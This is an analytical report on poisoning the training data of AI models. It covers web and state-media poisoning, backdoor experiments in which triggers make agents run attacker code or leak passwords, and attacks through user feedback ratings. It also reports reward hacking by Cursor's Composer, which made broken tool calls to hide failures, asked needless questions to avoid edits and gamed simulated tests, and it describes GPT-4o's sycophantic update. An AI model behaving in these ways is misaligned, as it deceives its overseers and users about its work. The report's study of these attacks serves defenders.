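Many widely reported cases of poisoning seem to involve live search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a reporter who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and named himself the best competitor among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated this less than 24 hours later, far too soon for a company to have trained and released a new model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a data-poisoning Reddit group with 46,000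 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to announce that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate when they repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, a situation known as a data void.

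Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own test was small and used only English. The chatbots could search the web, so the links are evidence of what they found while answering, and the test does not measure what the underlying models had learned in training.

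In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 from its English-language site a year later. Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items, so the Pravda pages are a tiny fraction of the archive, but they could make up a much larger share of the text on particular subjects.

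The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would continue with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US-Ukrainian biological weapons laboratories. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. Unless the developer removes duplicates, repeated crawling can put many copies of one page into a training set, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

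Being in the archive did not guarantee that the model learned a text. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, and the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta filters its data before training, which may explain the difference. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so the test could not show whether Pravda has influenced any model through training. DFRLab predicts that Pravda will almost certainly influence models this way.

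State media can influence models without any campaign aimed at crawlers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English when asked the same questions. They also compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This comparison shows only a correlation, but together with the memorised RT article it is fairly good evidence that models absorb state media in training. The evidence that sites like Pravda's have changed a model in the same way is much weaker.

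### Agreement between independent sites

Carlini and colleagues suggested accepting an item from the open web, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners also recommends this. An attacker would then have to control many websites instead of buying a single expired domain.

A crawling program can require several sites to confirm a claim before accepting it, but one operator can run many sites. The Pravda network had about 150 sites in early 2025, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they reposted material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. A program that only counted domains could treat one claim from this network as 150 separate confirmations. To avoid this, it would have to group sites that share an owner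 or copy each other's text, and owners can hide both the shared ownership and the copying. The rule also excludes true information that only one site has published, such as local news from a small town.

In some languages there may not be enough independent sites to compare. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a large public collection of crawled text. Such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. In Uyghur, a rule that required sites to agree would probably favour the government's version of events.

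Developers can also filter by source and subject. The Latvian company Tilde did both when preparing data for a model covering 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). The team first removed pages from domains on propaganda blacklists, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This filter takes little enough computation to run again after each crawl, but it removes honest articles about history and war along with the propaganda.

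## How many poisoned records are enough, and whether later training removes them

Someone who buys expired domains or times edits to an encyclopedia usually controls only a tiny part of a large model's training data. Until 2025, researchers mostly described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that attackers controlled, and one well-known experiment used 0.1%. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 web documents. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because attackers would have to write more as the training data grew.

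### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the clean data grew. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

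The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers detected this by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents.

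Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Each poisoned sample had slightly less effect when many arrived in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Bad records that arrive slowly may therefore do as much harm as the same number arriving at once.

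Both backdoors were simple, and the largest model was small compared with the leading commercial systems. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, limits the finding in its summary to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

A more harmful behaviour seems to need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the finished agent with 4 billion weights did this for only 1.4% of the prompts containing the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run.

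Ten times as many documents thus had much less effect, although they were also shorter. The 2,500 documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment's 250. The figure of 250 is an experimental result for particular documents, behaviours and models, so a company cannot assume that fewer than 250 bad records are safe.

### Poison in fine-tuning data

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, is too expensive for most companies to repeat. Many instead fine-tune a finished model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, often from their own records.

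Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and this barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula they fitted to the results expresses the relation:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The formula predicts that a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is unreliable beyond the range they tested.

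They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack's success rate to pass 80%, whether the full set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, mattered more than the size of the set. Across the settings they tried, the number needed varied from 20 to 90. An engineer who raises the learning rate to speed up a nightly job could therefore make the model easier to poison without changing the data.

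### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In these experiments, extra clean data made little difference to the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made the attack work. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that dilution strengthens a remedy.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The researchers told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so these 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the normal model had written for other users, the retrained model answered in German for 72% of the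 questions that mentioned Michael and none of the others. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, adding such lists raised the share of German answers to questions mentioning Michael from 0% to 98.7%.

The extra training time did not explain the change. Qwen3-8B still gave no German answers after training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers reached at most 4%.

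Three other experiments produced the same pattern:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour the researchers measured | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 outdated bird names, each with "Michael" in the request | Qwen3-8B answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a test, under a prompt asking for this | Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
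| 500 mislabelled images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch | A small classifier reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

"Misaligned" here means harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to the training task. The untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time, so the rise to 15.7% is real but modest. The researchers found that the language model judging the bird-name answers was lenient, so 71.9% may be too high.

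Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to an ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael), so the trait could go with either. The model tends to associate the trait with the task, the more prominent feature, so an ordinary question about something else does not elicit it. When the data also include clean examples of the same task without the trait, the task alone no longer predicts the trait, and the model associates the trait with the name instead.

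They express this in a simplified model, in which L is the fraction of the trait that the student shows when someone mentions the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (an exact match). The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the student's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Because the researchers chose the constants for illustration, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula.

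No model answered in German when the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, or when they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers. Replacing half of the clean lists weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Qwen3-8B needed at least about 500 poisoned lists to show the effect, even with 100,000 clean ones. Adding clean data also weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Gemma learned to answer in German without any clean data if it had 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

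The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to, because the training data Souly and colleagues used always included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues added. Souly and colleagues' pretraining data contained billions of tokens of ordinary text without the trigger, and their fine-tuning sets for Llama paired every poisoned request with a harmful request that the model refused. Both groups also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary.

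The results differ when poisoned data is very sparse. In the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents spread over 260 billion tokens would have left almost every batch without any poison, yet the attack worked. Clarke and colleagues saw success fall in that situation. The 250 documents openly displayed the unwanted behaviour, while the number lists carried only a faint statistical trace of it, which may be why the lists needed more repetition.

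The evidence for the dilution effect is also narrower. Apart from the small image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers built themselves. Most of them fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Gemma's weights, the German answers usually disappeared again later in training. Nobody has tested whether dilution strengthens poison during pretraining.

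### Why a percentage limit is a poor safety rule

Suppose a company accepts a data source whenever it estimates that attackers control less than 0.01% of it. This rule is much too loose for large collections and probably stricter than necessary for small ones. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, it would allow 26 million poisoned tokens. That is about 15,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or around 60 times the number that produced gibberish in their largest model. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, the rule would allow only one bad record, while the attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo needed dozens.

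Raising the share of poisoned records can make an attack less effective. Clarke and colleagues kept one training set at 30,000 number lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% again when all of them were. A security team that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that the batch is harmless, and then activate the backdoor by mixing it with good data from the lake.

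The type of trigger also matters. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poison made up 0.1% of the text whether the trigger was a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path. The largest finished agent ran the attacker's command for 10.5% of prompts with the rare string and 92.7% of prompts with the file path.

A count of poisoned records has limits too, but it is closer to what an attacker has to supply. Someone who can register 300 accounts or publish 300 pages can add 300 records, and the company's later growth does not make this harder.

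### An attacker who adds three records a day

Suppose the payment processor from the earlier sections handles 100,000 payments a day. The fraud ring from the first section now makes three small, recognisable purchases a day and never disputes them.

If the processor trains from scratch each night on the latest 90 days of data, the training set eventually contains 270 of these payments. With a 30-day window, it contains 90. The poisoned share is 0.003% in both cases, so a percentage limit gives the same result for both windows, even though one contains three times as many poisoned payments. If the business grows to a million payments a day, the share falls to 0.0003% but the counts stay the same.

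Souly and colleagues trained language models on text, while a fraud model usually learns from tables of numbers and categories, and nobody has shown that the same count applies. The processor's model might pick up the pattern from 20 payments or ignore 20,000, so a comparison with 250 doesn't show that the 90-day window, with its 270 records, is dangerous or that the 30-day window is safe. A shorter window does reduce the number of records that a patient attacker can have in any one training run, and the ring would need to make nine purchases a day to get back to 270. However, it also leaves the processor with less history, and many of the payments in a 30-day window would not yet have reliable labels.

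A warm start carries earlier influence forward, so exposure keeps adding up whatever the window.

| Method | Window | Poisoned payments in one run | Different poisoned payments behind the model's weights after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 30 days | 90 | 90 |
| From scratch | 90 days | 270 | 270 |
| Warm start | 30 days | 90 | 1,095 |
| Warm start | 90 days | 270 | 1,095 |

The last column shows exposure to poisoned records. Their influence on the model may grow more slowly, because training on later payments can weaken what the model learned from earlier ones. But while the attack continues, every nightly run also includes new poisoned records that reinforce the pattern.

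A long history of clean training may not protect a warm-started model either. Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through training, and gave each the same heavily poisoned batches. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches. In the Llama experiments, where the poison came after clean fine-tuning, 20 poisoned examples failed but 100 or more worked well.

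Once the ring stops, its payments no longer affect a model trained from scratch after 90 or 30 days, depending on the training window. In a warm-started model, how long the pattern lasts depends on how quickly training on clean data weakens it.

### How quickly backdoors fade

Souly and colleagues trained backdoors into Pythia that made it switch languages almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors' success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by step 3,000. In a separate run, they added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, and success then fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, each further drop of the same size takes several times as many steps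 as the one before. The first section's formula for warm starts, in which every run removes a fixed fraction of the old influence, would be too optimistic here.

Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero when all the poison came at the beginning.

Other models kept more of the backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with three coding agents that sent a file of passwords to an attacker whenever a trigger appeared in the code. Fine-tuning the agents on thousands of clean programming tasks cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good solutions to the tasks it attempts, then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100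 test inputs, so the one-point changes are too small to be meaningful.

These agents began with a backdoor that someone else had installed, as can happen when a company downloads a model and trains it further on its own data. The Microsoft security article *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same danger of poisoned datasets and checkpoints, which can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine.

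Clean training did even less to remove a backdoor from a model that controls a robot arm. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), researchers poisoned 1% of the model's training data, and a trigger then redirected the arm in 86.4% of trials. After 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the rate was still 73.4%. The same fine-tuning lowered the robot's success at its normal tasks from 95.2% to 90.2%, so continuing until the backdoor was gone would risk lowering it further.

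Even a remaining success rate of 7% can matter, because attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%.

### Filtering and safety training as a remedy

Developers can reply that they usually filter data before training and train the model to behave safely afterwards, and that these experiments leave out both protections.

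Filtering forces an attacker to submit more poisoned records. If the processor's filter caught 90% of the fraud ring's payments, only 27 would remain in the 90-day window, and the ring would have to make 30 purchases a day to restore the original 270. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that filtering by quality can remove most of the poisoned data in one type of attack. But removing most of the poisoned data may not stop an attack, because a few hundred records may be enough. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents still lets 250 through.

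A filter also can't catch poisoned records that contain nothing it can recognise. A person reading the poisoned number lists would have found only numbers and no German. The fraud ring's purchases are real payments that nobody disputes. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an Anthropic study by Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

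The evidence on safety training is mixed. Souly and colleagues tried to remove the language-switching backdoor by training their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, it took at least 100 such examples to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. This was a favourable test because the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove and could write examples against it, which a company unaware of a backdoor could not do.

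Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through ordinary training stages designed without knowledge of the backdoor. The models learned first from example conversations and tasks, then from human preferences between answers, and finally from reinforcement learning on computer tasks. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest agent succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Its success rate was low before these stages because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Later training made the backdoor usable, so a test immediately after pretraining would have missed it. Tests of general ability would also have missed it, since the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

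The backdoor also persisted more often in larger models. After all the stages, it still worked on 13.1% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Persistence did not grow with size in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues trained, and neither group tested models as large as the leading commercial ones.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a method designed for unknown backdoors. The defender first teaches the model a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments on one model with 8 billion weights, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs that included the second step, the original backdoor's success rate fell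 below 5%.

Sometimes the first step made the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted behaviour instead. Backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had installed several together, and the first step removed only about 36% of those. The researchers could check every result because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. A company using the method on its own model without knowing the triggers would see normal behaviour before and after, whether or not the method had worked.

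Retraining from scratch without the poisoned records avoids this uncertainty, but the company must know which records to remove. If it knows only when the attack began, it can go back to a snapshot from before that date. A processor that discovers the fraud ring after 200 days would need a snapshot at least 200 days old, but the default settings described earlier keep old data files for seven days. To use a warm start instead, it would also need a checkpoint from before the attack, because any later checkpoint may carry the pattern into the new model.

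## Models updated from user behaviour within hours

The payment processor in the earlier sections retrains every night but waits weeks for many of its labels. A company that runs an AI assistant can learn much sooner whether its model did well, because users accept or reject the assistant's work almost at once. Cursor, the coding-tool company that attackers reached through Fireworks, uses these reactions to update a model several times a day. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that its product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026. The accounts of its training use the old name.

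The model, Composer, is an agent. A programmer describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry it out.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Developers usually train coding agents by reinforcement learning in simulated environments, where a program scores the agent's work on an imitation of a programmer's computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), says the weakness of this approach is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The paper describes a training cycle that relies on real users instead.

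Software in the user's editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards, which are numerical scores for the work. A training program then calculates how to change the model's weights so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines. If it finds none, it releases the checkpoint, and users' reactions to that version feed the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day.

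Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

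0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

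Both loops need fresh data because the training method estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the average reward, and the estimate holds only for on-policy data, meaning behaviour that the current model produced. After an update, the interactions already collected come from an older model. The Composer team says training on them would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

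An interaction with Composer may therefore be used in only one update, whereas the payment of 1 March was used in about 90 training runs. But each update starts from the previous model's weights, so an interaction can still affect the model after it is no longer used as training data and has been deleted from the store.

Cursor may store and train on a user's prompts, code and editor actions only if the user has turned off Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor turns this setting on by default for team members, so the training data probably overrepresents people who work alone. An attacker with a personal account could contribute data by turning the setting off.

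Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or a margin of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the training meets its targets than that the code improved. Users may keep a faulty edit because they have not noticed the fault.

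### Two faults without an attacker

Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call removes the example from the data, so it carries no penalty. Training makes failed attempts less likely but not broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of what the model does on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

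The fraud model in the first section also affected which examples received labels, because a payment it blocked could never lead to a chargeback. Composer was a worse case because it could raise its average reward by keeping its failures out of the data.

The second fault came from the reward. Cursor based part of it on the edits Composer made, so Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking a worse choice than editing, however many questions Composer had already asked. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

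Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. This works as intended because users haven't asked Tab for a suggestion, but the same scoring can be harmful in Composer, where users have asked for a piece of work.

The broken calls came from a decision about which data to keep, and the needless questions from a decision about how to score it. No outsider had added false records. Cursor trained the next version mainly in simulated environments, and more such behaviours appeared. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a model that began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to use only the terminal. The team watches for such habits during training, but it can add a reward or penalty to correct one only after somebody notices it.

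Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults easier to find. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work does not get done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better. Both faults arose because the reward did not capture this. Users also notice a missing edit much more readily than a security flaw in code that runs.

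### A user who can only write prompts and rate answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an ordinary user could deliberately change a model through its feedback buttons. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating but cannot write training examples directly, because the model writes the answer.

The attacker gets around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approving the answer only when it is false. The choice has to be uncertain because the attacker could not approve a false statement that the model never produced, and approving one that it always produced would teach it little. In one version of the attack, the prompt also contains the question that the attacker wants the model to answer falsely for future users.

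The researchers ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They simulated the feedback records instead of collecting them from a live service. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of rated answers. Most experiments used KTO, which trains a model on single approvals and disapprovals. One used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which a user preferred one.

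They tested the trained models with two-choice questions and with ordinary open-ended ones.

| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned examples | Two-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal is real | 200 of 2,000 | 51%, or 65% with the question included (5% before) | Original answers returned |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before) | Original answers returned |
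| False financial news | 100 added to 10,000 clean | 73% (34% before) | Not reported |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, larger attack | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |
| A fictional animal is real, with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The two-choice results for false claims are striking because the attacker used only prompts and ratings, but they need careful interpretation. A model that guessed at random would choose the false statement half the time, so at 51% the model had lost its preference for the truth without adopting the attacker's claim. In the financial tests, the model already chose the false headline in 34% of cases before the attack, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to make things up. The result with 100 poisoned examples fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned records matters more than their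 share of the data.

The attack was mostly weak on open-ended questions, and few people ask a chatbot two-choice questions. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about the animal or the news, the models gave their original answers, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned. Getting false claims into 16% of answers took 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, in an experiment the researchers call preliminary. An attacker who supplied half of a large company's feedback would be easy to notice. With direct access to the training data, however, an attacker could produce the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers using 200 examples.

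Different training settings may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used one-fifth the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, because the model could otherwise break down.

Insecure code was the exception. The attacker promoted a setting that stops a program from checking whether it has connected to the genuine website, and the trained model used it in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it has already learned than to make it produce a new claim. Many real programs contain this setting, so it probably appeared often in the model's earlier training data.

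The effect under DPO was also small. The paper calls it "comparable" to the effect under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The 11% could also mean a rise of 11 percentage points, which would still be modest. The experiment shows that the attack can have some effect under a second training method, but it gives little reason to expect a strong effect.

### How much of this applies to Cursor

Cursor's users influence Composer mainly through their behaviour, and a reward based on behaviour is easier to distort deliberately than by accident. To reward an insecure edit, an attacker would have to leave it in a codebase and not complain about it. This takes more effort than clicking a feedback button, but the attacker writes the prompts and can work in a codebase that nobody else uses.

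Batch size makes a larger difference. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the model adjusted its weights after every 33 examples, about three of them poisoned, so 2,000 examples led to about 60 adjustments. Cursor pools billions of tokens before it changes the weights. An attacker who contributed 100 interactions of 20,000 tokens each to a cycle of two billion tokens would supply 0.1% of the data for one adjustment. According to the Composer team, the signal from users is so noisy that even genuine improvements show up only in large batches, so an attack of this size could be lost in the noise.

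Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest feedback might not cancel out an attacker's, because most of it concerns other subjects and neither supports nor opposes the behaviour the attacker promotes. Small changes in one direction could then add up over many cycles. The researchers did not test a loop like Cursor's, so their experiments don't show how many interactions an attack on it would need.

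Live training also has a defence that a fixed dataset lacks. If poisoning made Composer write code that failed, honest users would reject the code within hours and the next update would discourage it. The attack that worked best in the experiments is the most worrying one for a coding tool because this defence would miss it. A program that skips the check on a website's identity runs normally, so honest users would keep the edit and Cursor's loop would count it as a success.

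The remaining barrier is testing before release. CursorBench takes its tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Its description is only about 390 characters long. The team scores code quality, efficiency and behaviour towards the user as well as correctness, and replaces the tasks as people's use of the tool changes. These tests should catch a general decline in programming ability, but they would catch a bad habit in code for one service only if a task involved that service. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the attacks, so a test of that kind would not have caught the poisoned models.

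A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn a higher reward in the simulation. Cursor responds by making its simulations as realistic as possible. Tests in an environment the model recognises could misrepresent how it will behave for users.

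### An OpenAI update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update had made the model GPT-4o sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

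The update went through more kinds of review than Cursor describes for its five-hour cycle. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the rules had a whole section on the subject. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

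The A/B test was a poor way to find this fault because it relied partly on the same ratings that the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. Cursor's test of Composer 1.5 has a similar weakness, since it counted kept edits and dissatisfied messages. A measure not used in the reward, such as an independent security review of a sample of kept edits, would be more informative.

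OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day. Two days is fast for diagnosing a fault of this kind, but a model updated every five hours could go through nine or ten more checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before it. Engineers would have to find the first checkpoint with the fault. To go back, they would need a copy saved before the fault appeared, and each copy of Composer 2 takes up roughly a terabyte.

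Neither Cursor nor OpenAI blamed an attacker. The GPT-4o case is evidence that ordinary user feedback can move a widely used model in a direction its developer did not want, even when test results are good. We cannot tell from it whether a few hostile accounts could do the same, because millions of honest users were pushing the model in the same direction.

### Account limits, delays and staged release

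The simplest defence against a few hostile accounts is to limit how much each one can contribute. Suppose Cursor used at most five interactions per account in each cycle. An attacker who wanted to place 100 interactions in one update would need 20 accounts. An attacker with one account could spread them over 20 cycles, which would take about four days. The limit would therefore also have to apply over weeks or months.

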